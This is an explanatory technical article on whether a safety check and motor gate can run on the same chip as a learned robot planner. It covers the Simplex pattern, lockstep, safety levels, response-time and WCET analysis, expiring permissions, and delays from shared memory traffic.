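# Can a safety permission path share a chip with a learned planner?

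## What a permission path is and why designers put it on the planner's chip

A mobile robot arm that fetches parts in a factory can use a learned planner, a trained model that proposes actions based on camera images and an instruction. Nobody can fully verify how such a model will behave, so engineers put a simpler mechanism, the permission path, between the planner and the motors to allow or block each proposed action. The same arrangement suits vehicles and drones. To save cost, power and space, many designers run both on one piece of silicon, called a die. Sharing a die raises the question of whether the permission path still responds within a known time, and whether it keeps working when the planner or the hardware it runs on goes wrong.

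### One command on its way to a motor

Suppose the arm's planner is a vision-language-action model, which turns images, joint positions and a written instruction directly into movements. It runs on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer module for robots. The module is built around a system-on-chip (SoC), a die that combines ordinary processor cores (the CPU), a graphics processor (GPU) that accelerates the neural network, memory controllers and the interconnect between them. The CPU prepares the images, the GPU encodes them and generates the actions, and the CPU sends the result to the robot's controller. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on this module and found that one such pass takes between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, depending on the model.

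Because a pass takes so long, the planner produces a batch of actions each time and the controller works through them. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running these models, includes a trial with a UR10e, an industrial arm. The arm carried out 25 actions at 20 per second, then waited for the next batch. Each request took from 111 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds, depending on the underlying software. The 25th action starts 1.2 seconds after the first, so the image it was based on is by then at least 1.3 seconds old, and almost 4.9 seconds old in the slowest case, which is enough time for a person to walk into the arm's reach.

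The planner's picture of the scene cannot serve as the last safeguard. Suppose the 20th action in a batch swings the forearm to the left. Before the command reaches the motor, a check uses the latest laser scanner reading to compare the distance to the nearest person with the distance the arm needs to stop. If there is enough room, the command goes to the motor drive, which switches power transistors on and off to feed current to the windings, and the joint moves.

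The actuator gate is the last element that can pass or block the command. It may be a few lines of software, but some gates act on the power. Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design for Industrial Drives (IEC 61800-5-2)* describes a circuit of this type, whose uses include robot joints. The motor runs only if two input lines both carry 24 volts. If either drops to zero, a switch cuts a supply to the chips that drive the transistors, the transistors turn off and the motor coasts to a stop. Each line controls a different supply, so one stuck switch cannot keep the motor powered. Texas Instruments specifies a nominal response time of 10 milliseconds and a maximum of 200.

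The arm is in a safe state, meaning its hazard is under control, when its motor has no power. An arm that holds a load in the air also needs a brake to keep it from dropping. A drone in flight can't reach a safe state this way, because cutting its motors makes it fall. In the terms of *Implement safety-critical isolation using safety island architecture*, a tutorial from the processor designer Arm, the robot arm can be fail-safe, but the drone has to be fail-operational.

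The permission path is everything from the scanner, through the check, to the gate. A designer can protect the check's code well and still leave the check dependent on a scanner reading that passes through the planner's memory.

### The Simplex pattern

Many designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well but can't be verified with a simpler, verified controller that performs modestly. Decision logic normally lets the complex controller drive, and switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one can't recover.

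*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle through sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list only through a verified routine that cannot add, delete or alter items. A quick pass then checks that the output is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

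Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a motor command is correct. Sha's decision logic therefore checks only whether the machine will still be within its stability margin after the command, and rejects the command if not. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that have been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay where the secondary one could keep it stable.

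Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the pattern to a small neural network that balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. The pendulum's state *x* consists of two angles and their speeds. They used a model of the pendulum under the simple controller to estimate a matrix *P* such that the simple controller can recover from any state with *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1. The decision logic computes *x*ᵀ*Px*, switches from the network to the simple controller when the value reaches 1, and switches back once it falls below 0.1.

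Nesti and colleagues measured at most 0.4 microseconds to compute the number, compared with up to 3,976 microseconds for a round trip through the neural network. They acknowledge that one bad command could push the pendulum past the point of recovery within a single step, so a guarantee would require testing the predicted next state. They left out this prediction partly because time and computing resources were limited.

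*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still adopts Simplex as the runtime layer for learned controllers because fully verifying realistic ones remains out of reach. Simplex does not specify where the simple parts run, but one variant, System-Level Simplex, runs them on dedicated hardware.

### Faults, lockstep and safety levels

A proof that the simple controller's code is correct holds only while the hardware executes that code correctly. Engineers distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is the cause, such as a short circuit, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or a programmer's mistake. An error is the wrong internal state that follows, such as a stored stopping distance of 0.2 metres instead of 1.2. A failure is wrong behaviour at the output, such as the gate letting through a command that it should have blocked.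 Many faults never cause a failure. For example, a flipped bit does no harm if it is in memory that no program reads again.

Lockstep is a way to catch errors before they become failures. Two cores execute the same instructions while a comparator checks their outputs cycle by cycle (Stroud, 2018, *Evolving safety systems*). A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which core is at fault. Adding a third core makes a majority vote possible. Lockstep uses two cores to do the work of one, and it can't detect a bug in the program because both cores then produce the same wrong result.

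Standards grade how much protection a system needs. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. In Stroud's example, a car's brakes need the highest levels and the motors in the driver's seat need lower ones.

Such a level covers both how carefully developers avoided design mistakes and how well the hardware copes with random faults, and a chip can score differently on the two. For its motor gate, Texas Instruments pairs SIL 3 with a target of less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. NVIDIA claims a development process up to ASIL D for its Thor chip, but only ASIL B for random hardware faults. On the IEC scale, it claims SIL 2 for random faults, and SIL 3 for a small safety section of the chip. A buyer who sees "ASIL D" on a product sheet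 has to ask whether it refers to the development process or to random faults.

### Four places to put the check

The placements below run from least to most separation.

| Where the check runs | What it has to itself | What it still shares with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Same core | Its own program | Core, caches, operating system, memory, clock, power supply, die |
| Another core, same operating system | A core and that core's private cache | Operating system, outer cache, interconnect, memory, usually clock and supply, die |
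| Safety island on the same die | Processors and memory, often also clock, reset and supply | Silicon, package, heat, the board's input power, often the route to sensor data |
| Separate chip | Its own silicon and package | Circuit board, often input power and cooling, any sensor data that arrives through the SoC |

On a shared core, the check runs only when the operating system gives it the processor. Xu and colleagues found that a planner on a GPU still uses the CPU. For one model, GR00T N1.7, image preparation on the CPU rose from 12 to 39 per cent of the time for a pass once faster software had shortened the rest.

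In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), Chen, Feng and colleagues moved a small drone's untrusted controller to its own core on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap four-core board. They ran both the untrusted controller and the safety side on one Linux kernel. They recommended a verified operating system for the safety side but knew of no autopilot hardware that worked with one.

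A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into virtual machines, gives somewhat more separation without new hardware. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used one to run Linux and the neural network on three cores and a small real-time operating system on the fourth. The safety side can then keep running if Linux crashes, though both sides still depend on the hypervisor and the same main memory.

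A safety island has processors that never run the planner. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes Carfield, a research chip whose island has three physically isolated cores in triple lockstep. NVIDIA gives the island on Thor its own power rail and clocks, and in one of its robot safety designs, the logic that sends stop signals runs on that island. In the stricter sense, an island is part of the SoC. Arm also uses the word for separate microcontrollers, which blurs the most important distinction here, whether the safety processors share a chip with the planner.

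A separate chip is usually a safety microcontroller that supervises the SoC and can force the safe state. Designers can combine it with an island, as NVIDIA does in some versions of its Thor line. But a separate package does not make the chip independent, because a surge can destroy both chips if they share one unprotected supply. Texas Instruments explicitly leaves common-cause failures, in which one event disables two elements, to whoever builds its motor gate into a product.

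### The case for one die, and the doubts

Limits on size, weight, power and cost have pushed designers towards SoCs that mix critical and non-critical work, according to *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026). Nesti and colleagues similarly argue that separate computers for planner and safety functions do not suit machines where these limits are tight, because they duplicate hardware.

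The power argument is convincing for small systems. *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (Gurkaynak, Rossi and Benini, 2025) presents a chip that runs critical tasks and AI accelerators together within 1.2 watts, and a second computer could easily use up much of that budget. But the factory arm's Jetson AGX Thor draws 40 to 130 watts, and a small microcontroller adds little to that. The argument is much stronger against a second full computer than against a second small chip.

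On a large machine, sensor data is a better reason to share a chip. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover whose laser scanner returns up to 300,000 points every 100 milliseconds. Software on the safety side reduces these to three distances, to the left, ahead and to the right. A slow link is enough to send three numbers to another chip, but sending all the points, or a stream of camera images, takes a fast link and a receiver that can process them. On a shared chip, the data may already be in memory that the safety check can read. Messages between the two sides are also fast. In more than 99 per cent of 10,000 trials, 64 bytes went from one virtual machine to the other and back within 10 microseconds.

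Sharing a chip also raises doubts. Nesti and colleagues point out that AI accelerators and their software are designed for good average speed, which leaves their delays highly variable, and that programs compete for caches, buses and memory banks. Hardware barriers can keep the planner and the permission path out of each other's memory, but *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* reports that, for several such barriers on chips with the open RISC-V instruction set, suitability for real-time use is not well enough understood. Software barriers also don't help if the chip overheats.

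### Two claims that can come apart

Saying that a permission path can safely share a die means claiming both bounded response and fault containment. Bounded response means that, under stated assumptions, the time from a hazardous condition to the safe state never exceeds a known limit. Fault containment means that no fault on the planner's side can stop the permission path from working correctly. Sha lists these as separate properties to verify and calls them "timeliness" and "protection".

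Containment alone does not bound the safety side's response time, as a drone flight by Chen and colleagues showed. In the drone's untrusted container, they ran a program that only read or wrote a large array. The container, which they assumed to be isolated, kept the program off the safety side's cores and out of its memory. The drone still drifted and soon crashed, because the program had overloaded the path to main memory that all four cores share. When they limited how fast the program's core could access memory, the drone wobbled and then steadied.

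The opposite case can occur on a small controller chip that has no memory protection but gives the check the highest priority. The check interrupts the planner every 10 milliseconds and never takes more than 1 millisecond. If a bug in the planner's code overwrites the stored stopping distance with a smaller number, the check still responds on time but approves movements that end in a collision.

Timing figures therefore cover only half of the problem. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, report that the decision logic on their mobile robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, almost 150 times as long, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case. But even a proof that the logic never takes longer than 4.13 milliseconds would not show whether a fault in the learned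 controller could corrupt it. Delay and corruption also need different remedies, since a limit on memory traffic would not have protected the stored stopping distance and memory protection would not have kept the drone in the air.

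## The response bound and what it has to include

The 4.13 milliseconds that Jäger and colleagues recorded covers only their robot's decision logic. The response bound has to cover the whole way from hazard to safe state, which for the factory arm takes six steps:

- Sensing: the scanner's beam sweeps across the person.
- Transfer: the reading travels to the memory that the check reads.
- Waiting: the check waits for its turn on the processor.
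- Checking: the check works out whether the arm still has room to stop.
- Output: the gate cuts power to the motor.
- Stopping: the arm comes to rest.

Some of the delay occurs before any computing starts. *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling* (Audsley, Burns and colleagues, 1993) describes a scheduler that checks for new events at fixed intervals. If an event arrives just after a check, the scheduler notices it a full interval later. Similarly, a person who steps into view just behind the scanner's beam stays undetected until the next sweep.

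Engineers calculate the bound by adding up the longest possible time for each step, even though all six steps will rarely take their longest at once. *The Importance of Time*, a guide to timing in safety standards from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the same practice for safety networks.

### How much time there is

The response bound has to fit within the process safety time. In IEC 61508, this period starts with a failure in the machine or its control system that could lead to a hazardous event. It ends at the deadline for completing the protective action. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* gives a shorter definition, in which the period ends when the hazardous event would occur if the safety function did nothing.

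ISO 26262 has a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Engineers can usually record exactly when a fault occurred, but current practice relies on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins, so an FTTI that looks precise can be based on a rough estimate. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard also calls for engineers to divide the interval between detecting the fault and reacting to it, but gives very little guidance on how.

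Both definitions start with a fault, but a person can also walk up to an arm that has no fault. For this case, Analog Devices calculates the process safety time from the robot's top speed, its braking time and the person's walking speed. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second reaches a stationary hazard about 312 milliseconds after the scanner detects them 500 millimetres away from it. The designer can gain time by having the scanner detect people further away.

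Detecting faults inside the permission path also takes time. If a self-test checks for corrupted memory every 100 milliseconds, a wrong stopping distance can remain in use for that long before the arm begins to stop. The test interval plus the reaction time must therefore also be shorter than the process safety time. Analog Devices notes that this matters less when a second channel can still bring the machine to its safe state.

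### A time budget for the arm

As an illustration, suppose sensing takes at most 20 milliseconds, including the wait for the next sweep and the transfer to memory. The check, including any wait for the processor, takes 1 millisecond, the output takes 4, and the arm needs 175 to stop. The total is 200 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 320 millimetres.

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far safeguards must be from the hazards they protect against. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the current edition, from November 2024:

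*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

Here *S* is the required separation distance and *K* is the approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving hand or arm. *T* is the overall response time, including a tolerance and the time the machine takes to stop. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and *Z* covers effects such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

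The real distance therefore has to be larger than 320 millimetres, which is only the first term. If the arm moves towards the person, the formula gains another term. An arm that starts at 1 metre per second, keeps that speed for the first 25 milliseconds and then brakes evenly for another 175 milliseconds travels about 113 millimetres further. The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) also excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

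A fast check is weak evidence of a fast response, because the check takes up little of the budget. If the arm's check were as fast as the one on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the total would fall only from 200 to 199 milliseconds, and the distance the person covers would shrink by less than 2 millimetres. The output step can affect the total far more. If it took 200 milliseconds, the maximum for the Texas Instruments motor gate, the total would be 396 milliseconds and the person would cover 634 millimetres.

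A check that is usually fast can still ruin the budget if it sometimes has to wait a long time.

### How long the check can wait

A program's worst-case execution time, or WCET, is the longest it can take to run on given hardware. Puaut (2017) stresses in a lecture that WCET describes a piece of code in isolation and is not the response time. On a shared processor, the response time also includes the time the check waits while other programs run.

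Many real-time systems give each task a fixed priority, and a task that becomes ready interrupts any task with a lower one. Audsley and colleagues give the longest response time under this scheme as:

*R* = *C* + *B* + Σ ⌈*R* / *T*<sub>j</sub>⌉ × *C*<sub>j</sub>

- *R* is the check's worst-case response time, from when it is ready to run until it finishes.
- *C* is the check's own WCET.
- *B* is the longest time a lower-priority task can hold up the check, for example by holding a lock on data that both use.
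- Σ adds up the delay from every task *j* with a higher priority than the check.
- *C*<sub>j</sub> is the WCET of task *j*, and *T*<sub>j</sub> is the shortest time between two of its starts.
- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number, so ⌈*R* / *T*<sub>j</sub>⌉ is the most times task *j* can start while the check is unfinished.

*R* appears on both sides because a longer response leaves more time for interruptions. One solves for *R* by setting it to zero on the right, computing a new value, and substituting each new value back in until it stops changing.

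In an example from the same paper, with its time units read as milliseconds, the check needs 5 milliseconds and must finish within 12. One higher-priority task needs 1 millisecond at most once every 50 milliseconds, and another needs 2 milliseconds at most once every 9. Nothing blocks the check, so *B* is zero. The first round gives 5. The second adds one run of each higher-priority task, giving 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. The third gives 8 again, so the check always finishes within 8 milliseconds.

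Now suppose a lower-priority task can hold a lock that the check needs for 2 milliseconds. The rounds give 7, then 10, then 12, and 12 again. The 2-millisecond lock adds 4 milliseconds to the response time because the extra delay lets the second task interrupt once more. If the lower-priority task holds the lock for 3 milliseconds, the response time becomes 13 milliseconds and the check misses its deadline.

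Late messages cause a similar jump. Audsley and colleagues consider a task that needs 6 milliseconds and shares a processor with a higher-priority task that runs for 3 milliseconds every 12. The simple formula gives a response time of 9 milliseconds, within the deadline of 10. But if the higher-priority task sometimes waits up to 4 milliseconds for a message, two of its runs can fall close together and both interrupt the lower-priority task, raising its response time to 12 milliseconds. To account for this, they add the longest message delay to *R* inside the brackets.

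The formula is useful only if the software keeps every term within a known limit. Davis (2013), in *A Review of Fixed Priority and EDF Scheduling for Hard Real-Time Uniprocessor*, explains that simple locks do not limit how long a high-priority task waits. While a low-priority task holds the lock, medium-priority tasks can keep interrupting it, and the high-priority task that needs the lock waits for all of them. Better locking rules limit the wait to one use of the shared data.

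Ordinary robot software may not provide such limits. *ReDAG-RT* (2026) examines ROS 2, a common framework for robot programs, and finds that its default way of running tasks doesn't limit how long a task can be blocked or wait in a queue. A designer therefore can't calculate the response bound for a check that runs on ROS 2 without changing how it schedules tasks.

The formula also assumes one processor, no faults and a known *C*. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* points out that on a chip with several cores, *C* changes with how the other cores use shared memory, which the scheduler does not control. The mathematics also needs checking. Davis mentions that later work corrected a published analysis for a related type of scheduling because some of its results were too optimistic.

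### What counts as proof of an execution time

Engineers can obtain *C* by static analysis, by measurement or by statistical estimation, and "provable" means something different for each.

A static analysis tool maps the possible paths through the compiled code and, without running it, uses a model of the processor to find the slowest one. The Trustworthy Systems research group's project page, *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, requires the result to be a safe upper limit that covers every path. People usually have to supply limits on how many times loops repeat, because the compiled code does not contain them.

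The tools compute an upper bound on the WCET, not its exact value. As TUHH's *WCET Basics* explains, a method that could find the exact value for any program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The bound is "provable" in the sense that no run can take longer, provided the processor model and the loop limits are correct. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey of these methods by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, attributes much of the difficulty to caches, pipelines and branch prediction, which make a processor faster on average but harder to model. Static bounds are often far above the longest time the program actually takes.

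To estimate the worst case by measurement, engineers run the program many times and record the longest time, often adding a margin such as 20 per cent. TUHH's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* calls this highly unsafe, because nothing guarantees that the tests included the worst case. The 4.13 milliseconds reported by Jäger and colleagues is a longest observed time, so the true worst case may be longer, and a safety argument requires an upper bound.

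Standards differ on how much a response time can rely on measurement. According to Analog Devices, IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety networks, accepts measurements only as a plausibility check on a worst-case calculation. According to Pilz, ISO 13855 allows the maker of a new machine to measure its overall response time and use the highest of ten results. Ten stops may be enough to characterise a brake, but they would almost certainly miss a software delay that occurs once in a million runs.

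A probabilistic estimate gives the chance that a run exceeds a certain time, usually by fitting a statistical distribution to measurements and extending it beyond the longest one. "Provable" here refers to a probability that holds only under certain assumptions. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) stresses that these assumptions concern the hardware and the conditions in which the program runs. If a new version of the planner uses memory differently, the old measurements may no longer apply.

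Even a tiny chance of running late adds up when a check runs often. A check that runs 100 times per second, with a one-in-a-billion chance of running late each time, will run late about once every 2,800 hours on average. A late check is dangerous only if someone is close to the arm at that moment, but the rate of late checks is still about 3,600 times the limit on dangerous failures that Texas Instruments sets for its motor gate.

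A static bound can also be lost, as happened with seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Researchers completed a full WCET analysis of it in 2011. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, recount that the analysis tool then fell out of maintenance and the kernel changed. Arm also stopped publishing instruction timings for its processors, though it later resumed for simpler cores. As a result, seL4 lost its hard real-time guarantees.

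Sillitoe and colleagues are rebuilding the analysis for a RISC-V processor whose design is open. They use random tests to find the longest delay of each part of the processor, then try to prove that no input can cause a longer one. They expect to finish this step in early 2027. With placeholder delays and loop limits, the slowest kernel operation currently takes 21 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds at one billion cycles per second. They call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, but a delay of that size would be 21 times the arm's entire allowance for the check.

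Trustworthy Systems reports that the kernel usually takes longest when it destroys its own internal objects, and that a designer can avoid this by denying programs the right to request it. But on a commercial SoC, a static bound also depends on how much the manufacturer discloses about the processor.

### Permission that expires

The arm's safety can depend much less on *C* if permission expires. Suppose the gate blocks commands by default and each approval expires 10 milliseconds after the scan it is based on arrives. To keep the arm moving, the check has to renew permission using a newer scan before the current approval expires.

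If a person steps into the scanner's view at time zero and the checker hangs, the first scan that shows the person arrives within 20 milliseconds. The last scan without the person arrived earlier, so permission based on it expires before 30 milliseconds. Output and stopping take another 179 milliseconds, for a total of at most 209 milliseconds.

| Step (illustrative) | Checker works | Checker stalls |
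|---|---|---|
| Sensing and transfer | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Check, including its wait | 1 ms | never finishes |
| Remaining permission | withdrawn by the check | up to 10 ms |
| Output | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Stopping | 175 ms | 175 ms |
| Total | 200 ms | 209 ms |
| Distance walked at 1.6 m/s | 320 mm | about 334 mm |

This works only if the timer keeps running when the checker fails. If both depend on the same clock and that clock stops, permission never expires, which is one reason to put the timer outside the die.

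The gate must also refuse renewals based on old scans. Otherwise, a faulty checker could repeatedly read the same empty scene from memory and keep the arm moving towards someone who isn't in it. The gate therefore needs a trustworthy number or time stamp for each scan.

An ordinary watchdog timer acts when a program stops sending a regular signal, but it does not check whether the data behind that signal are new. Analog Devices describes an output chip, the ADFS5758, that drops its current to zero if its microcontroller stops communicating. This provides the expiry, but the microcontroller could keep sending messages based on old data. For safety uses, the company recommends a watchdog that also reacts to signals that arrive too early, because these also indicate a fault.

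Permission must last at least as long as the gap between scans plus the time taken to check one. If it lasts 10 milliseconds and the check takes 1, scans must arrive no more than 9 milliseconds apart, or the gate will stop a healthy arm. The laser scanner on Nesti and colleagues' rover delivers data every 100 milliseconds, so permission would have to last at least 101. If sensing also took up to 100 milliseconds, the arm's total response time with a stalled checker would be 380 milliseconds, during which a person could walk 608 millimetres.

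The bound of 209 milliseconds does not include *C*. If the check runs late, the arm stops unnecessarily and the factory loses some production, but nobody gets hurt. For a machine that can safely stop, the longest observed time may therefore be enough evidence for the check's timing, as long as there is stronger evidence for the sensor, the timer, the gate and the brakes. This makes a shared die much easier to justify, but it does not address a check that returns the wrong result on time.

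The transfer still needs a time limit, because the gate will treat a scan as new when it arrives, even if the planner's memory traffic has delayed it by 50 milliseconds. Timing the permission from when the scanner took the reading would solve this, but the scanner and the gate would then need synchronized clocks.

Microchip's *System Design Approach* describes a broader version of the idea, in which a powerful unit performs the safety function and a weaker, independent unit supervises it. The supervisor can be fairly slow because the process safety time is typically much longer than the main unit's reaction time. The output may be wrongly on for a while, but the supervisor must switch it off before the process safety time runs out.

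### When stopping is not safe

Letting permission expire works for the arm because the arm is safe without a command. A drone in flight constantly needs new motor commands. A car at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres in 200 milliseconds, and if the gate blocks its commands, it keeps moving without steering. For these machines, the gate has to hand control to a fallback controller, which must compute the right commands on time.

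Suppose a faulty planner accelerates a car sideways at 3 metres per second squared when the car is half a metre from the edge of its lane. The car would cross the edge after 0.58 seconds, but the fallback has to take over sooner because it also has to cancel the sideways speed the car has built up. If it can steer back equally hard, it has to start within 0.41 seconds. Sensing, waiting, checking, switching and the fallback's first computation all have to fit into that time. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to commercial trucks.

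After that first command, the fallback has to keep meeting its deadlines until the car has stopped somewhere safe or the drone has landed. A timer can detect that a fallback is late, but it can't supply the missing command. The evidence for *C*, and for every other term in the response-time formula, therefore matters far more here than it does for the arm.

One option is to remove the faulty program and let the others continue. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents PAIR, a hardware addition for small single-core controllers. When a monitor reports that a task has left its permitted instruction sequence, PAIR stops the task and keeps it from running again. In a simulated medical device, an attacker took over the communication task while a syringe pump was delivering a dose. PAIR stopped the task, and the pump still completed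 the dose, about 1.15 milliseconds earlier than without the attack because fewer tasks were competing for the processor.

Removing a task also takes time, about 136 microseconds on the prototype. Suppose a higher-priority task would normally delay the fallback by 2,000 microseconds. If PAIR removes the task after 500 microseconds, the fallback finishes 1,364 microseconds earlier. If PAIR removes it after 1,950, the fallback finishes 86 microseconds later than it would have with no fault. A designer has to include that extra delay in the bound.

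The PAIR paper acknowledges that removing a compromised task may be wrong if the task is critical, as in a vehicle. It suggests running such a task once more before removing it, which would add another full execution to the response time. PAIR also assumes that tasks do not depend on each other. If it removes a planner that holds a lock, a fallback that needs the same lock could wait forever.

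## Delays from shared memory and interconnect, and how to limit them

A check that takes 1 millisecond on an idle chip can take much longer when a planner runs beside it, even if the check has a core to itself. This timing interference arises because the processor cores, the GPU and the camera interfaces share the path to main memory. The scheduler does not control this path, so *C*, the check's worst-case execution time, depends on how much data the planner moves.

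### How planner traffic delays one read

Suppose the arm's check needs a laser measurement that the scanner has just delivered. The memory read passes through caches, the interconnect, the memory controller and a bank of main memory, and planner traffic can delay it at every stage.

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Each core usually has a private cache, with a larger shared one behind it. When the shared cache is full, every new item replaces an old one. A planner that reads a lot of data can therefore evict the check's data between runs, and the check has to fetch it from main memory again.

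The interconnect carries requests from initiators, the units that can start a transfer. These include cores, GPUs and direct memory access (DMA) engines, which copy data without help from a core. Under AXI4, a widely used interconnect standard, an initiator can move up to 256 units of data, called beats, in one burst. Initiators commonly take turns in a fixed rotation. Each gets the same number of turns, but an accelerator may move 256 beats in one turn, while a core that needs 8 bytes moves only one beat.

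Writes can cause an even longer wait. Once the interconnect has accepted a write's address, it usually reserves the write channel for that initiator until all the data have arrived. Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) point out in *AXI-REALM* that AXI4 sets no limit on the time between the address and the data. A DMA engine copying from a slow device can therefore hold the channel idle while it waits for data.

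The memory controller queues requests and reorders them to raise total throughput. It also saves up writes and sends them in large batches, because switching the memory's data lines from writing to reading takes time. A read that arrives during a batch may have to wait for the rest of it.

Main memory, or DRAM, consists of banks, each a grid of rows and columns with one row open at a time. To read from a different row, the bank has to close the open row and open the new one. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum time between accesses to different rows of the same bank as 45 to 65 nanoseconds, a figure that has hardly changed across generations of memory. Different banks can work in parallel, but each bank has to handle such requests one at a time. If the check's read is queued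 behind 30 planner requests for different rows of the same bank, and each takes 60 nanoseconds, the read waits 1.8 microseconds.

The stage that matters most depends on the chip. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied GB10, the processor in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer. It timed a chain of CPU reads, each of which had to finish before the next could start. The average read time rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the GPU streamed data from memory. The share of reads that missed the cache barely changed, so the delay came from slower memory service rather than eviction. A program that only did arithmetic kept its full speed.

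### Why a learned planner causes so much traffic

The weights of a neural network, the numbers it learned in training, often take up gigabytes, while the caches on a chip hold megabytes. The GPU therefore has to read the weights from main memory again on every pass. A data centre can share each read among many requests by handling them in one pass, but a robot usually has only one request at a time.

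Zhang and Ma calculated the memory traffic for Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the GPU reads 15.2 gigabytes in 69 to 74 milliseconds. This uses 205 to 220 of the 273 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA specifies for the memory. The robot tasks they ran on the CPU moved at most 1.6 gigabytes per run.

Robot planners put a similar load on memory. Xu and colleagues found that memory bandwidth limits the stage that generates the actions on the Jetson AGX Thor. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) classes the image encoder and the language part as limited by memory on Thor too, although computing speed limits them on most other GPUs. It attributes this to Thor's low-power memory, which delivers about 270 gigabytes per second, compared with about 1,000 on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090. Faster software for such a planner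 does not relieve the memory pressure on the check, because the GPU still has to read the same weights, and it reads them in less time.

The check and the planner also compete with the sensors for memory. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, reports that memory contention alone slows some planners from about 30 outputs per second to 6–12 under realistic sensor load. These figures are for planners, but the survey also notes that control software on the CPU waits behind tasks that use memory heavily.

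Zhang and Ma ran four CPU jobs typical of a robot on GB10 while a language model ran on the same chip. One of the jobs, which builds a map of nearby obstacles from laser scans, resembles the arm's check. The jobs took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server with an H200 GPU, which has its own memory, they did not slow down. In a separate test on GB10, a CPU thread read 30 gigabytes per second alone but only 6.6 while Qwen3-8B was running.

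GB10 is a close but imperfect stand-in for Thor. Both have 128 gigabytes of the same type of memory at the same nominal speed. But GB10 has its CPU and GPU on separate dies in one package, and Zhang and Ma did not repeat the test on Thor, so a check could slow down more or less on Thor than it did on GB10.

Giving the planner less of the GPU helped little. Zhang and Ma cut the GPU from 48 processing units to 8, the minimum, and the CPU tasks remained almost as slow. Lowering the GPU's clock from 2.4 to 1.1 gigahertz improved the CPU tasks' median time by only 7 per cent and halved the language model's output. Protecting the check requires controlling the memory traffic.

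### Limiting traffic in software

In 2018, Chen and colleagues used memory traffic to crash a quadcopter equipped with a Raspberry Pi 3B. A container on the drone confined untrusted programs to one of the four cores and stopped them from raising their own priority, but did not limit how fast they could access memory.

MemGuard, a Linux kernel module that gives each core a budget of memory accesses per period, saved the drone in another flight. A counter in the processor tracks the accesses and triggers an interrupt when a core uses up its budget. MemGuard then halts that core's work until a timer restores the budget at the start of the next period. Chen and colleagues set the budget high enough for the complex controller to run normally.

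The recovery shows that a bandwidth budget can keep this drone in the air, but it doesn't prove that the safety controller will always meet its deadlines. Chen and colleagues left that hard real-time proof to future work.

MemGuard also reacts slowly. According to *ETM2* (2026), its periods are typically 1 millisecond, because shorter ones cause more interrupts and overhead. A core can use its whole budget at the start of a period. If the budget is a tenth of what the memory can deliver, the core could still saturate the memory for 0.1 milliseconds at a time. A check that normally takes 0.1 milliseconds could run entirely within that burst.

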